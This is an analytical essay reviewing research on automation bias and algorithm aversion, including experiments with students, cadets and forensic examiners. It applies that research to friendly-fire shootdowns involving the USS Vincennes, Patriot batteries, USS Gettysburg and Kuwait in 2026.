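Automation researchers call relying too much on an aid "misuse" and neglecting a useful one "disuse", which correspond roughly to automation bias and algorithm aversion. Mary Dzindolet and colleagues studied both with students at Cameron University in Oklahoma. The students looked at slides of Fort Sill, a nearby army base, and decided whether each contained a camouflaged soldier.

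Nearly 275 students took part in the three experiments that Dzindolet's team published in 2002. Many relied on their own judgement even when the aid had done better. The students said they favoured automated aids over human ones, but they were more likely to neglect an automated aid. The researchers suggested that people expect a machine to be nearly perfect, so its mistakes stand out and they stop relying on it.

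In three further experiments, published in 2003, students initially trusted the aid, but after seeing it make mistakes they distrusted it even when it was reliable. Explaining why the aid might make mistakes restored their trust and increased their reliance on it, whether or not that trust was warranted. An army that tells its operators "the software sometimes mistakes shadows for soldiers" could therefore make them trust a poor detector more, so operators also need to know how often it makes such mistakes.

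The gap between stated trust and behaviour also appeared among professionals. Ranes, Vogl and Atchley (2025), in *The Relationship Between Trust, Control, and Automation Reliance in High-Demand Aviation Tasks*, had 17 US military aviators handle four simulated cockpit tasks at once, with automation that was 70% or 90% reliable. Using the automation more improved their scores. Their answers to trust questionnaires did not predict how much they used it, but they were more likely to follow its prompts when their workload was high. Seventeen people are too few to rule out a modest link between stated trust and use. Still, a commander should not rely on a crew's opinion of a system to predict how they will use it.

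### Graded alarms

Most alarms are either on or off, so an operator cannot tell a strong detection from one that barely crossed the threshold. A graded alarm, which researchers call a likelihood alarm, has two or more levels.

The imaginary launcher detector from earlier shows how grading alerts could help. It raised 1,094 alerts, of which 95 were correct. Suppose its designers add a second, higher threshold and label the alerts above it "likely launcher" and the rest "possible launcher". If 60 launchers and 20 other vehicles pass the higher threshold, 75% of the "likely" alerts are correct, compared with about 3% of the 1,014 "possible" ones. The detector is no more accurate, but an analyst with time for 80 checks can use them on the "likely" alerts.

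In 1988, Robert Sorkin and colleagues tested graded alarms, which used colours or synthetic speech to indicate how likely a signal was. People did a tracking task while also watching a set of numbers for signs of a signal. They found that graded alarms could help people divide their attention between the two tasks and did not necessarily add to the mental load.

Rebecca Wiczorek and Dietrich Manzey compared graded and on-off alarms in a 2014 experiment in which people again did two tasks at once. With the graded alarm, people trusted the system more, complied with more of its alarms and did better at both tasks. In some conditions they could also check an alarm against the raw data. Checking improved their responses to both kinds of alarm, and they did best with a graded alarm they could check. With the on-off alarm, checking took so much attention that they did worse at the other task.

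Neither experiment involved weapons. Grading alerts could also lead analysts to miss real launchers. In the launcher example, 35 of the 95 are among the "possible" alerts, and an analyst who learns that nearly all of those alerts are false may stop opening them. Stephen Dixon and colleagues reported in 2007 that false alarms harmed performance more than misses did in a similar two-task experiment. People whose aid was prone to false alarms responded less well to its alarms and also relied on it less when it was silent.

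### Labels on faces and fingerprints

A border officer who reviews a face match usually sees the software's answer before comparing the faces. In 2018 Matthew Fysh and Markus Bindemann reproduced this situation with pairs of photographs labelled as the same person, different people or "unresolved". Most of the labels were correct. In all three experiments, people judged the faces less accurately when the label was wrong.

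In 2020, John Howard, Laura Rabbitt and Yevgeniy Sirotin asked 376 volunteers to rate how similar pairs of faces were. Some volunteers saw no label, while others saw the label "same" or "different" and believed it came from a computer or a person. The label moved their ratings by a full step on the response scale. Its supposed source made no difference, although the volunteers trusted computers more than people to match faces.

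The labels did not change how well the volunteers could tell matching from non-matching pairs (d′ in signal detection theory), but they did change the volunteers' criterion for calling a pair a match (c). So the volunteers were still looking at the faces, but a "same" label made them accept a weaker resemblance as a match. A supervisor who sees that reviewers are paying attention therefore cannot conclude that they are checking independently.

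This limits the value of human review. If the software wrongly labels two strangers "same", the reviewer becomes more likely to agree and miss the error. One remedy is to record the reviewer's rating before revealing the software's answer, much as FBI examiners must now describe a crime-scene print before they see a suspect's.

The order of names in a candidate list also acts as a label. In a study published in 2012, Itiel Dror and colleagues tested its effect on 23 working fingerprint examiners. They inserted 3,680 lists of 15 candidates each, or 55,200 comparisons, into the examiners' normal casework and varied the position of the matching print. Its position affected how often examiners wrongly excluded it or called it inconclusive. False identifications were more common near the top of a list, even when the matching print was further down.

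The order of the candidates is informative, since good software usually ranks the right print high. But an examiner who judges the first candidate more leniently counts the software's ranking twice, once in choosing the candidate and again in judging the ridges. A laboratory can avoid this by shuffling the list and hiding the scores before the examiner sees it. This takes longer because the examiner must then compare all 15 candidates with equal care.

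An earlier experiment by Dror, David Charlton and Ailsa Péron used a blunter label. They gave each of five examiners a pair of prints that the examiner had declared a match about five years before, but said that the prints were the ones from the FBI's error in the Mayfield case. Four of the five changed their answer; three now said that the prints did not match, and one could not decide. The sample was very small, and a famous error is an unusually strong hint, but all five examiners were experienced and were judging the same prints as before.

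### "Extensively tested" or "still undergoing testing"

Labels and alarm grades describe a single output, but a system also comes with a general description, such as a manufacturer's claim that it has passed its tests. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) measured how much such a description matters with about 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, Sweden, Japan, Russia and China. The Russian and Chinese samples represented only city dwellers.

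Participants had to decide whether a pictured aircraft belonged to their own country or to an adversary by comparing features such as the shape of its wings and tail. They began with five practice rounds, in which they had no time limit and learned whether they were right. In the ten test rounds that followed, they had 10 or 7 seconds to answer, and part of the aircraft was hidden. After each answer, most participants received a recommendation and could change their mind. Participants in a control condition received no advice, and their first answer stood.

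The recommendation came from either an "AI algorithm" or a "human analyst". In one version the adviser had "undergone extensive testing and training" for the task, and in the other it was "still undergoing testing and being trained". The researchers made the advice right or wrong at random, so the extensively tested adviser was no more accurate than the other.

People changed their answer in 23% of the rounds in which they received advice. There were only two possible answers and the advice was right half the time, so the adviser would have contradicted the first answer in about half of the rounds. If people rarely abandoned an answer that the adviser supported, they switched in slightly under half of the disagreements. Yet during practice they had averaged only 2.65 correct answers out of five, when guessing would average 2.5.

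The description of the adviser made little difference. Describing the adviser as extensively tested raised the rate of switching by about 1.7 percentage points for the algorithm and about as much for the human. The effect was mainly among people who already trusted AI. Those with below-average trust paid little attention to the description.

Horowitz and Kahn focused more on people's background in AI. They combined knowledge, familiarity and experience into one index and estimated how often people would switch their answers after advice from the algorithm. The rate was 20% for those with the least background, 25% for those in the middle and 16% for those with the most. The researchers see this as a case of the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate how well they understand it.

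That reading is plausible, but some of the people who switched were correcting a mistake, so switching doesn't always indicate automation bias. The top of the curve also depends on very few people, since only 25 of the 9,016 respondents answered both knowledge questions perfectly. Participants who had done badly in practice provide better evidence that background helps. When they changed their answers, the share of correct changes rose from about 50% to nearly 70% as their background in AI increased.

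### West Point cadets and civilians

Because the participants in the earlier survey were not soldiers, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026, *What is Human in Judgment?*) repeated the experiment in May 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who had attended university and were no older than 25.

The cadets were much better at the task, with 77% of their practice answers correct, compared with 52% for the civilians. They also changed their answers less often and paid more attention to the adviser's description, whether the adviser was a human or an algorithm. Cadets changed their answers in 8.5% of rounds when the adviser was described as extensively tested and in 4.6% when it was described as still undergoing testing, while the civilians' rates were 11.7% and 11.4%. The paper's text gives overall rates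 of 6.5% for cadets and 11.6% for civilians, but its summary tables give 14% and 23%, about twice as high, so these percentages are safer as comparisons than as absolute rates.

Kahn and colleagues take the cadets' response as a sign of well-calibrated trust. In real life, a tested system probably is more reliable than an untested one, so the cadets' habit is sensible. In the experiment, however, the description was unrelated to how often the advice was right. The cadets responded to a claim about testing, which helps them only if the claim is true. A contractor who described a poor product as "extensively tested" would have more influence on the cadets than on the civilians.

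The researchers then looked at how often people followed bad advice. They included only rounds in which the AI gave advice and the participant could see enough of the aircraft to check it.

| | Cadets | Matched civilians |
|---|---|---|
| Easier rounds with AI advice | 516 | 1,592 |
| Switched to a wrong answer on wrong advice | 20 | 143 |
| As a share of all these rounds | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| As a share of rounds with wrong advice (adjusted estimate) | 8.3% | 18.2% |
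| Did not switch after correct advice | 229 | 718 |
| As a share of all these rounds | 44.4% | 45.1% |

The figures of 3.9% and 9.0% make people look more resistant to bad advice than they were. The paper describes the analysis as limited to advice that contradicted the participant's first answer, but the total of 516 rounds must include nearly all those with AI advice, whether the advice was right or wrong. Each of the 236 cadets had five easier rounds, and four of the nine experimental conditions involved AI advice, so the expected total for all such rounds is about 524.

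In about half of those rounds the advice was correct, so there was no wrong advice to follow. A separate analysis in the paper uses only the rounds with wrong advice and adjusts for differences between the groups, such as sex, age and practice scores. It estimates that cadets followed the wrong advice 8.3% of the time (95% confidence interval 4.4% to 12.1%) and civilians 18.2% of the time (15.0% to 21.3%). The cadets still did better by about the same ratio, but they followed wrong advice about one time in twelve when they received it, rather than one in 25.

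A more serious problem with the 44–45% figures for rejecting correct advice is that they appear to include people whose first answer was already correct. The researchers counted a rejection whenever someone did not switch after correct advice. If about 258 of the cadets' rounds had correct advice, the 229 "rejections" would be 89% of them. If the cadets' first answers were right 77% of the time, as in practice, only about 59 of the 258 would have needed correcting. The cadets would have corrected 29 of these and rejected good advice in the other 30, about half of the cases in which it could have helped. This is a rough estimate, but it shows that the similar percentages for cadets and civilians do not establish that the two groups were equally averse to the algorithm.

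It is also unclear why the cadets followed wrong advice less often. Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education and experience with AI may explain it. The cadets did score higher on the index of AI background, at 0.41 against 0.25. But in the adjusted analysis, neither that index, trust in AI, nor the practice score predicted who would follow wrong advice. Other differences may matter, such as a habit of sticking to decisions or more care over a survey their course director had sent.

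Timing also complicates the comparison, because the civilians answered in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, after chatbots had made AI's mistakes familiar to many people. The researchers argue that the aircraft task did not change and that the average person still knew little about AI. They may be right, but surveying a new sample of civilians in 2025 would have settled the question.

No lives depended on the cadets' answers, and they received bonus points worth 0.1% of their course marks for completing the survey, whichever aircraft they picked. An aircraft was already on the screen in every round, so the experiment could not show whether people overlook a threat when the software raises no alert. That error could be more common among operators who spend hours watching a screen with few alerts.

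### Is overtrust the main danger?

Many warnings about military AI focus on overtrust. The 2023 *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy*, which nearly 60 countries had endorsed by October 2024, urges states to train personnel in ways that reduce automation bias. Kahn and colleagues suggest that overtrust gets this emphasis because AI errors tend to be plausible and therefore hard to spot, and because people blame others more for harmful actions than for harmful failures to act.

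Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues recruited 81 trainee officers at the Australian Defence Force Academy for *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?* Each trainee played the gunner of a remote-controlled weapon while watching 12 video clips of about 20 seconds, and could shoot only after positively identifying hostile intent. In some clips a stranger appeared with a rifle or a camera, and in others with a gun or a phone. The clips had labels like those produced by object-recognition software, which were either correct or wrong, or had no labels.

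The labels made no detectable difference to the trainees' decisions. The researchers suggest that the trainees trusted what they saw themselves. With only 81 participants, the experiment could have missed a small effect, and in combat even one extra wrongful shooting in a hundred would matter. Still, the result is evidence against the assumption that people always give weight to a label on the screen.

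How well people can see for themselves may explain much of the disagreement. The Australian trainees could see the object in the stranger's hands clearly enough to judge it. In the virtual-reality experiment by Gardony and colleagues, US soldiers relied on the aid more when the figure was far away. Strangers' faces are hard to match even in good photographs, and labels had a strong effect on that task. Workload seems to have a similar effect, since the aviators followed more prompts when they were busy. It is a reasonable guess that people defer to the software most when they are least able to catch its mistakes, but no single experiment here varied all of these conditions.

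Operators' aversion to automated aids can also lead to deaths. If an aid correctly shows "friend" and the soldier shoots anyway, the result is the same as if the soldier had believed a false "enemy". Kahn and colleagues cite the crew of the USS Vincennes, which shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, as having rejected a correct output, though that reading is disputed. Training that only teaches operators to doubt the software could therefore cause some of the deaths it is meant to prevent.

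There is still reason to expect overtrust to grow. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera, which found that people made more automation-bias errors with a consistently very accurate aid than with one whose accuracy varied. In the aircraft experiments the advice was wrong half the time, and even the better automation in the aviators' cockpit was wrong one time in ten. Modern detection software may go hundreds of alerts without a mistake, and by then the operator may have stopped checking. A ten-round survey cannot measure that change, so its low rates of automation bias are weak evidence of how operators behave after a hundred hours with a good system.

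### Novices and experts

Horowitz and Kahn defended their use of the general public partly by arguing that junior personnel, not senior officials, would identify aircraft, and that there was no reason to expect them to do it differently from anyone else. Their later study weakens that argument, because the cadets followed wrong advice about half as often as civilians of similar age and education. But the cadets were students who had learned the task a few minutes before the test, so their answers don't show what a radar operator with ten years' experience would do.

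Studies of people who compare faces and fingerprints for a living suggest that experience alone does little to prevent mistakes. In 2015 David White and colleagues tested software that searches passport photographs for possible fraud and returns a list of similar faces. Students made mistakes on more than half of the lists for adult faces. Passport officers who used the system in their daily work did no better. Specially trained facial examiners outperformed both groups by 20 percentage points.

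The specialists' advantage shows that training and selection can improve accuracy. But Dror's fingerprint examiners were also specialists, and the order of the candidates still affected their decisions. An expert who is better at telling faces or prints apart has a higher d′, but a label can still shift that expert's c.

Experts may have more reason to trust a label, since they have seen the software be right so often. They also get feedback that a laboratory experiment lacks, though in some jobs it is rare. An air-defence crew may never learn what most of its "unknown" tracks were, and a fingerprint examiner learns of a false match only if somebody later proves it wrong. An organisation can supply the missing feedback by slipping test cases with known answers into ordinary work, some with deliberately wrong labels, as Dror's team did with its lists. It would then have error rates for its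 own operators and software, and would not have to rely on rates from experiments with students and cadets.

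## Air defence: friendly and civilian aircraft taken for threats

Experiments cannot put participants under missile attack, so most evidence of how crews treat automated detections in combat comes from inquiries into their mistakes. In four episodes between 1988 and 2026, American or allied forces shot down an Iranian airliner, a British bomber and five American jets after mistaking them for threats. Investigators have established where the mistake arose in the first three episodes, and it was somewhere different each time.

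### USS Vincennes, 1988

On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Strait of Hormuz when Iran Air Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas for Dubai. Airliners shared the airfield with the Iranian air force. The cruiser shot down the Airbus seven minutes after takeoff, killing all 290 people on board.

Rear Admiral William Fogarty led the American inquiry, whose report is the U.S. Department of Defense's *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988). His team compared the crew's memories with tapes from Aegis, the ship's combat system, which combines radar, IFF and weapons control. The table compares the recorded data with what people said and did. Distances are in nautical miles (1.85 kilometres).

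| Time (GMT) | What Aegis recorded | What people said and did |
|---|---|---|
| 06:47 | New contact 47 miles away, IFF mode 3 code 6760 | An operator labelled it "unknown, assumed enemy" |
| 06:50 | 34 miles, 6,160 feet, mode 3 only | The identification supervisor reported a mode 2 reply and a possible F-14 fighter |
| 06:51 | 29 miles, 7,000 feet | The air-warfare officer reported an F-14 to the task force commander |
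| 06:52 | 20 miles, about 10,000 feet | The captain, Will Rogers, held his fire |
| 06:53 | 16 miles, 11,230 feet | Soon afterwards, an operator began reporting that the aircraft was descending |
| 06:54 | 10 miles, 12,950 feet at launch | Rogers turned the firing key |

The airliner climbed all the way, inside its assigned air corridor, sending the code that the control tower had given it.

The F-14 identification came from a separate device that the identification supervisor used to challenge aircraft by hand. It showed a mode 2 reply with the code 1100, which the ship's intelligence linked to Iranian F-14s. The airliner had no mode 2 equipment. The device accepted replies only from a chosen distance, which did not change as the selected aircraft moved. The supervisor had selected the airliner as it left Bandar Abbas and kept it selected for almost 90 seconds, so the device was still accepting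 replies from the airfield while the airliner flew towards the ship. Fogarty concluded that the reply probably came from a military aircraft on the ground, whose signal travelled unusually far because of the weather. This explanation fits the settings and the conditions, but nobody established which aircraft replied.

The supervisor announced a possible F-14 over the internal voice circuit, and another operator labelled the track "F-14" on the ship's large screen. The label did not show that the identification depended on one reading. The tactical information coordinator, who helped to manage the air picture, challenged the aircraft again and received only a mode 3 response. This did not rule out a fighter, because American ships had detected Iranian military aircraft using every mode. It should still have made him less certain that the aircraft was an F-14, but he remained convinced.

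The coordinator was also the main source of the reports that the aircraft was descending, but two separate measurements contradict him. The ship's radar put the airliner at 13,500 feet when the missile hit, and its transponder had reported 12,900 feet three seconds earlier. Sailors on a nearby frigate, USS Sides, also saw it climbing. Three others on Vincennes shared the coordinator's belief, but the reviewers could not tell whether they had reached it independently.

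Navy doctors suggested that stress had led the coordinator to fit the data to the attack he expected, which they called "scenario fulfilment". Fogarty also thought the coordinator might have read out the range, which really was falling, instead of the height. Some of the wrong heights may date from after the missile struck. The ship's report that day gave 7,800 feet, and Fogarty traced one sailor's memory of that figure to the airliner's height 33 seconds after the strike.

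Captain Rogers had a different explanation, involving a second aircraft. The airliner's track number changed from 4474 to 4131, and the system reused 4474 for the second aircraft. When an operator called up 4474 for five seconds at 06:52, that aircraft was 110 miles away, flying at 11,900 feet and 448 knots. Anyone who asked for the old number would have read out the wrong aircraft's details. Dotterway (1992), in *Systematic Analysis of Complex Dynamic Systems*, a thesis at the US Naval Postgraduate School, compared the recorded and remembered figures and supported Rogers's explanation. In the tapes, the crew reported the target's speed as 445 knots, which supports Rogers because it is close to the second aircraft's speed and well above the airliner's 385. But a mix-up of numbers does not by itself explain why the coordinator repeatedly reported a falling altitude at ranges that fitted the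 airliner.

On either explanation, the air-warfare officer could have caught the error by checking the console directly in front of him, which could show altitude when the large screens could not. He passed the coordinator's reports to Rogers without checking it and later said he had no reason to doubt them. General George Crist, who headed US Central Command, issued him a letter of censure for this, but the Secretary of Defense ordered it withdrawn.

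Other checks also failed. One officer had seen the contact slowly climbing and called out that it might be a commercial aircraft, and Rogers raised a hand to acknowledge him. Two sailors on Sides thought the contact was an airliner and said they told their tactical officer, who did not remember hearing it. The task force commander approved the engagement on condition that the ship first warn the aircraft. He had no live data link, so his approval added no evidence that it was an F-14.

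The crew also took the aircraft's silence as a sign that it was hostile. They sent repeated warnings on a military distress frequency and a civilian one. Fogarty thought the pilot was probably too busy with the climb to monitor the civilian frequency, and that the warnings did not make clear which aircraft they were meant for. So an unanswered voice warning is weak evidence of hostility, for much the same reasons as an unanswered IFF challenge.

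### Did Aegis correctly identify the airliner?

The Aegis system on the Vincennes measured the airliner's course, speed and height correctly and received its real IFF code, but it never classified the aircraft as an airliner. People applied the labels "assumed enemy" and "F-14". Some accounts hold that the crew rejected a correct output because Aegis had "correctly identified" the airliner, but the tapes do not support that claim about Aegis. The radar operators could not tell a large aircraft from a small one. Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, wrote in his review that Aegis was "never advertised as being capable of identifying the type of aircraft".

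Algorithm aversion is the wrong description, because the crew had no correct identification to reject. Overtrust fits one step, the belief in a single mode 2 reply. The other errors were mostly misreadings, which then spread by word of mouth. Fogarty thought Rogers might not have fired if he had relied only on the Aegis data. That is a reason for officers to look at the measurements themselves, but it is not evidence about whether they should obey a classifier.

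The reviewers disagreed about whether the mistakes mattered. Crowe argued that without the F-14 label, Rogers would still have had to treat the contact the same way, as an assumed enemy that came from a military airfield, was closing on the ship and ignored warnings. Crist thought the report of a rapid descent "may have been pivotal". I think Crist has the better argument, because Rogers had already held his fire at 20 miles because his crew detected no radar signals from the aircraft. This shows he was weighing the evidence, and a steady climb would have been an important part of it. Fogarty himself called altitude one of the most useful signs that an aircraft has no hostile intent.

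### Patriot in Iraq, 2003

In the Patriot cases, the software mislabelled the aircraft. Patriot is an American ground-based missile system. Its radar tracks objects in the sky, and its computer classifies them by features such as speed, height and flight path. In semi-automatic mode, an operator decides whether to fire. In automatic mode, the system fires at targets that meet its criteria unless an operator stops it.

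On 23 March 2003 a British Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait after a mission over Iraq. A Patriot battery near the border classified it as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar transmitters. The battery's crew saw a missile symbol coming straight at them, challenged it by IFF (identification friend or foe) and got no reply. They fired in self-defence and killed both men on board the Tornado.

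A British board of inquiry, whose findings the Ministry of Defence published in 2004, attributed the classification to the computer's criteria for anti-radiation missiles. These were very broad because they covered such missiles from all over the world, and a jet descending to land could meet them. The board thought the criteria should have been much tighter and reflected the weapons that Iraq was known to have.

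IFF failed on both the aircraft and the battery. The board found no firm evidence that the Tornado had answered any challenge during the flight, and suspected a power fault that would not have triggered a warning to its crew. The battery could send the encrypted mode 4 challenge but lacked the codes for mode 1, the simpler backup. Its communications equipment had not yet arrived from the United States, so the battery's crew had only an indirect radio link to their headquarters and could not easily compare their track with anyone else's. New Lines Magazine's *A ‘Friendly Fire’ Incident in Kuwait Points to the Peril of AI* (2026) also describes failures by both the aircraft and the battery.

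The crew had about a minute to decide. The board concluded that if they had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. But the army had trained them to react quickly and trust the system, and had spent little time teaching them to recognise false alarms. This is a much clearer case of automation bias than the Vincennes, though the crew still had little contrary evidence, since their check got no reply.

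Ten days later, on 2 April, a Patriot unit shot down a US Navy F/A-18 over Iraq and killed its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White. This time the system had reported a ballistic missile. Paul Scharre's 2018 book *Army of None* describes the track as probably a false one caused by interference between Patriot radars operating close together. After the loss of the Tornado, crews had kept their launchers on standby as a precaution. When the track appeared, an officer ordered a battery to bring its launchers to "ready". The battery was in automatic mode, so it fired as soon as the launchers were ready, and White's aircraft was in the missiles' path.

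By this account, the officer had not meant to order a shot. Standby had been the human check, so leaving standby removed that check. A real ballistic missile would normally also have shown up on infrared satellites or other radars, but nobody checked those sources before the launch.

In a third incident, on 24 March, the pilot of an American F-16 fired at the radar of a friendly Patriot battery after receiving a warning that a surface-to-air missile radar was tracking him. The missile damaged the battery's equipment but hurt nobody.

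### Rare errors and millions of opportunities

In 2005 the Defense Science Board, a panel that advises the Pentagon, judged Patriot a success against ballistic missiles, nine of which the system had engaged. The Board also found that the mode 4 IFF (identification friend or foe) system had performed poorly, that units did not share their radar pictures as well as people assumed, and that Patriot's operation was too automatic for a war with few enemy missiles and many friendly aircraft.

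The board pointed out that coalition aircraft had made about 41,000 flights in the presence of about 60 Patriot units. If every unit could have seen every flight, there would have been 2.5 million chances to mistake a friendly aircraft for a missile, and two fatal mistakes would be a rate of less than one in a million. The real number of chances was smaller, because no unit saw every flight. But the units engaged only nine real missiles, so 2 of their 11 engagements, or 18%, were against friendly aircraft. The low base rate of missiles explains how a system that almost never misclassifies an aircraft can still be wrong in a large share of its engagements.

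John Hawley, a psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory who had worked on Patriot since its early years, studied the same incidents for the army. He concluded that they happened because the army had automated control of the system without thinking through what was left for the operators to do, and had then trained them in routine drills that did not teach them to judge the computer's output. Tests in the 1980s had already revealed problems with classification, but Hawley thought Patriot's apparent success in the 1991 Gulf War encouraged people to trust it anyway.

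The Defense Science Board mainly recommended giving operators more control over the system's actions. Hawley's work suggests that this is not enough. The crew that shot down the Tornado had control over the decision to fire, but they had neither the training nor the information to suspect that the symbol was wrong.

### USS Gettysburg, 2024

In the early hours of 22 December 2024, the cruiser USS Gettysburg fired at two F/A-18s returning to the carrier Harry S. Truman in the Red Sea. The cruiser's crew had mistaken the jets for anti-ship cruise missiles fired by the Houthis, the armed movement that controls much of Yemen. TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* describes the navy's investigation, which it released in December 2025.

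The first jet's crew initially thought the missile was heading for a Houthi weapon. When it turned towards them, they ejected, and both survived. About a minute later, a second missile approached another F/A-18. The pilot lit the afterburners and kept a hand on the ejection handle. The missile passed one or two aircraft lengths behind the jet and fell into the sea.

Gettysburg's IFF equipment had been failing intermittently. It sometimes displayed old replies, omitted mode 5 replies, or failed to match replies with the tracks that ships and aircraft shared. Link 16, the radio network through which friendly forces report their own positions, had also dropped out repeatedly in the preceding days and hours. The people on watch did not know that the IFF system was not working.

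The crew's ignorance of the fault changed how they interpreted a missing reply. Suppose, for illustration, that a working system fails to show a reply from one friendly jet in 50, while a cruise missile never replies. A missing reply is then 50 times as likely from a missile as from a friendly jet. If a fault makes the system miss half of all friendly jets, it is only twice as likely. Suppose also that, before any IFF challenge, the odds that a contact near the carrier is a missile are 1 to 20. After a missing reply, a crew who believed the system worked would put the probability of a missile at 71%, while a crew who knew about the fault would put it at 9%.

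Other sources of information were also weak. The ship had restricted its main radar while its helicopter landed, and restored full coverage only shortly before the engagement. The radar plane overhead had problems with its radar. Gettysburg was in charge of air defence for the whole strike group but had operated with it on only 7 of the previous 45 days, and its crew had not helped plan that night's strikes on Yemen.

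Other people called for a ceasefire at the last moment, which could have served as a check, but the crew ignored or did not hear them. The navy concluded that the captain's decision to shoot was "wrong when measured against the totality of information available", and that action at several levels could have prevented it. TWZ reports that the investigators acknowledged that he had a poor picture of the situation, which his team could not restore, but held that he could have understood and reduced the problems beforehand. The navy relieved him of command about a month after the incident.

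This is a harsher judgement than Rogers received, although Rogers's equipment was working and the Gettysburg captain's was not. The difference may partly reflect how much time each had, since the faults on Gettysburg had been visible for weeks, while Rogers had less than four minutes from the first warning to the decision. The investigators also used slightly different standards. Fogarty judged Rogers by what his crew had told him, while the Gettysburg investigators judged the captain by all the information he could have had.

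A senior officer told reporters that the navy had found the IFF fault across the fleet. The navy has spent more than $55 million since the incident correcting deficiencies in Aegis and has started 15 training initiatives.

### Kuwait, 2026

At about 7 a.m. on 2 March 2026, the third day of the war between the United States and Iran, Kuwaiti forces shot down three American F-15E fighter-bombers. All six crew members ejected and survived. CENTCOM's *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026) attributes the losses to "Kuwaiti air defenses" during attacks by Iranian aircraft, ballistic missiles and drones, but does not specify the weapon.

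Many people at first suspected that a Patriot battery had shot down the US F-15s. New Lines Magazine presented the incident as a warning about AI systems but acknowledged that nobody knew whether software or people were at fault. The evidence now points away from a Patriot. Within a day or so, Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Aircraft Suspected of Shooting Down US F-15s* cited people familiar with the matter who suspected at least one Kuwaiti F/A-18 and said ground fire was no longer the leading theory. The Daily Beast's *Trump Humiliated by Allied Pilot* (2026) relays a *Wall Street Journal* report, based on unnamed sources, that a single pilot fired three missiles. Binnie (2026), in *Iran conflict 2026*, calls that account uncorroborated.

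If a fighter pilot fired the missiles, automation may have had little to do with the loss. The pilot could still have acted on a wrong label from a radar or a ground controller, but no public evidence shows this. In September, Valduga wrote in *Três F-15E dos EUA foram destruídos por fogo amigo* (2026) that public information still did not fully explain the misidentification. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Aircraft Combat Losses in Operation Epic Fury* (2026) lists the three jets as destroyed by friendly fire, which settles who was responsible for the loss but does not explain how the mistake arose.

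A former US Air Force pilot told Air & Space Forces Magazine that a pilot on air defence should first challenge an unknown aircraft by IFF and, if there is no friendly reply, fly close enough to identify it by eye. He added that flying without a transponder does not by itself show hostile intent. It is unclear whether the F-15Es had their transponders on or whether the Kuwaiti pilot tried either check.

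Iran has offered its own explanation. In June, three men whom Iranian state television presented as pilots said they had flown two F-5 jets below 50 feet to bomb an American base in Kuwait, and that the confusion led a Kuwaiti fighter to attack the F-15Es. They dated the raid to the second day of the war, but the shootdown happened on the morning of the third. A raid the day before could have made Kuwaiti crews nervous, but it would not explain a mix-up between aircraft flying at the same time. The men also had an obvious reason to claim credit.

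Later in the same war, on 4 December 2026, an American F-16 pilot ejected near the Strait of Hormuz after what Central Command, in its preliminary investigation, called "incorrect targeting by another U.S. aircraft", according to CBS News' *Downing of U.S. F-16 fighter jet near Strait of Hormuz*. Slayton (2026) reports in *F-16 that crashed in Strait of Hormuz went down after ‘incorrect targeting’* that it is unclear whether anything hit the jet. The Pentagon now plans to use "incorrect targeting" as its standard term instead of "friendly fire". Either phrase could describe a crew that misidentified an aircraft or one that identified it correctly and hit it by accident.

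### Real attacks and the cost of waiting

The table compares the cases by the point at which the identification went wrong.

| Case | What the equipment showed | What the crew believed | Check available | What failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vincennes | A climbing aircraft; one stray mode 2 reply | A descending F-14 | Altitude on the officer's console | People misread the data and passed it on unchecked |
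| Tornado | An anti-radiation missile, no IFF reply | The same | A longer look; other units' radar | The software's classification, which the crew accepted |
| F/A-18, 2003 | A ballistic missile | The same | Satellites and other radars | The software's classification, then an automatic launch |
| Gettysburg | Contacts without reliable IFF | Cruise missiles | Ceasefire calls; knowledge of the IFF fault | Faulty equipment and a crew unaware of it |
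| Kuwait | Not public | Not public | IFF, then a look at the aircraft | Not public |

The crews all had good reason to expect an attack. Rogers was in a gunfight, and American commanders had warned of Iranian action over the holiday weekend. Iraq was firing ballistic missiles in 2003. The Houthis had launched drones and missiles at the Truman group within hours of the American strikes. In Kuwait, an Iranian drone had killed six American soldiers the day before the F-15Es went down.

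A real attack makes it more likely that a given contact is hostile, so a crew can reasonably fire on less additional evidence. But an attack also puts more friendly aircraft in the air. By the day after the Kuwait incident, 200 fighters had taken part in the American operation. A crew under threat may notice only the first effect. Crews' experience can also mislead them. In the month before the Vincennes incident, American ships in the Gulf issued 150 challenges, of which 125 went to Iranian military aircraft and only two to airliners. Yet at least 1,775 commercial flights passed through a single control centre in the region in one week that July. Ships challenge aircraft that worry them, so a sailor who judged traffic by the challenges alone would badly underestimate the number of airliners.

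Waiting to fire can also get people killed. In May 1987 the crew of the frigate USS Stark let an Iraqi jet approach, and it hit the ship with two missiles that killed 37 sailors. Fogarty listed that attack among the influences on Rogers's decision to shoot down Iran Air Flight 655 in 1988.

The earlier formula for acting on uncertain evidence gives a rough estimate of how sure each captain needed to be before firing. If only lives count, and failing to stop an attacker would kill 37 people while shooting by mistake would kill 290, shooting is justified only when the probability of an attack exceeds 290 / (290 + 37), or 89%. If Rogers feared losing 400 people, roughly a whole crew, the threshold falls to 42%. Both thresholds are high enough for the difference between "unknown" and "F-14" to matter, which counts against Crowe's view that the label changed little. For Gettysburg, with two people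 in each jet and 37 deaths from a missed missile, the threshold is only 5%.

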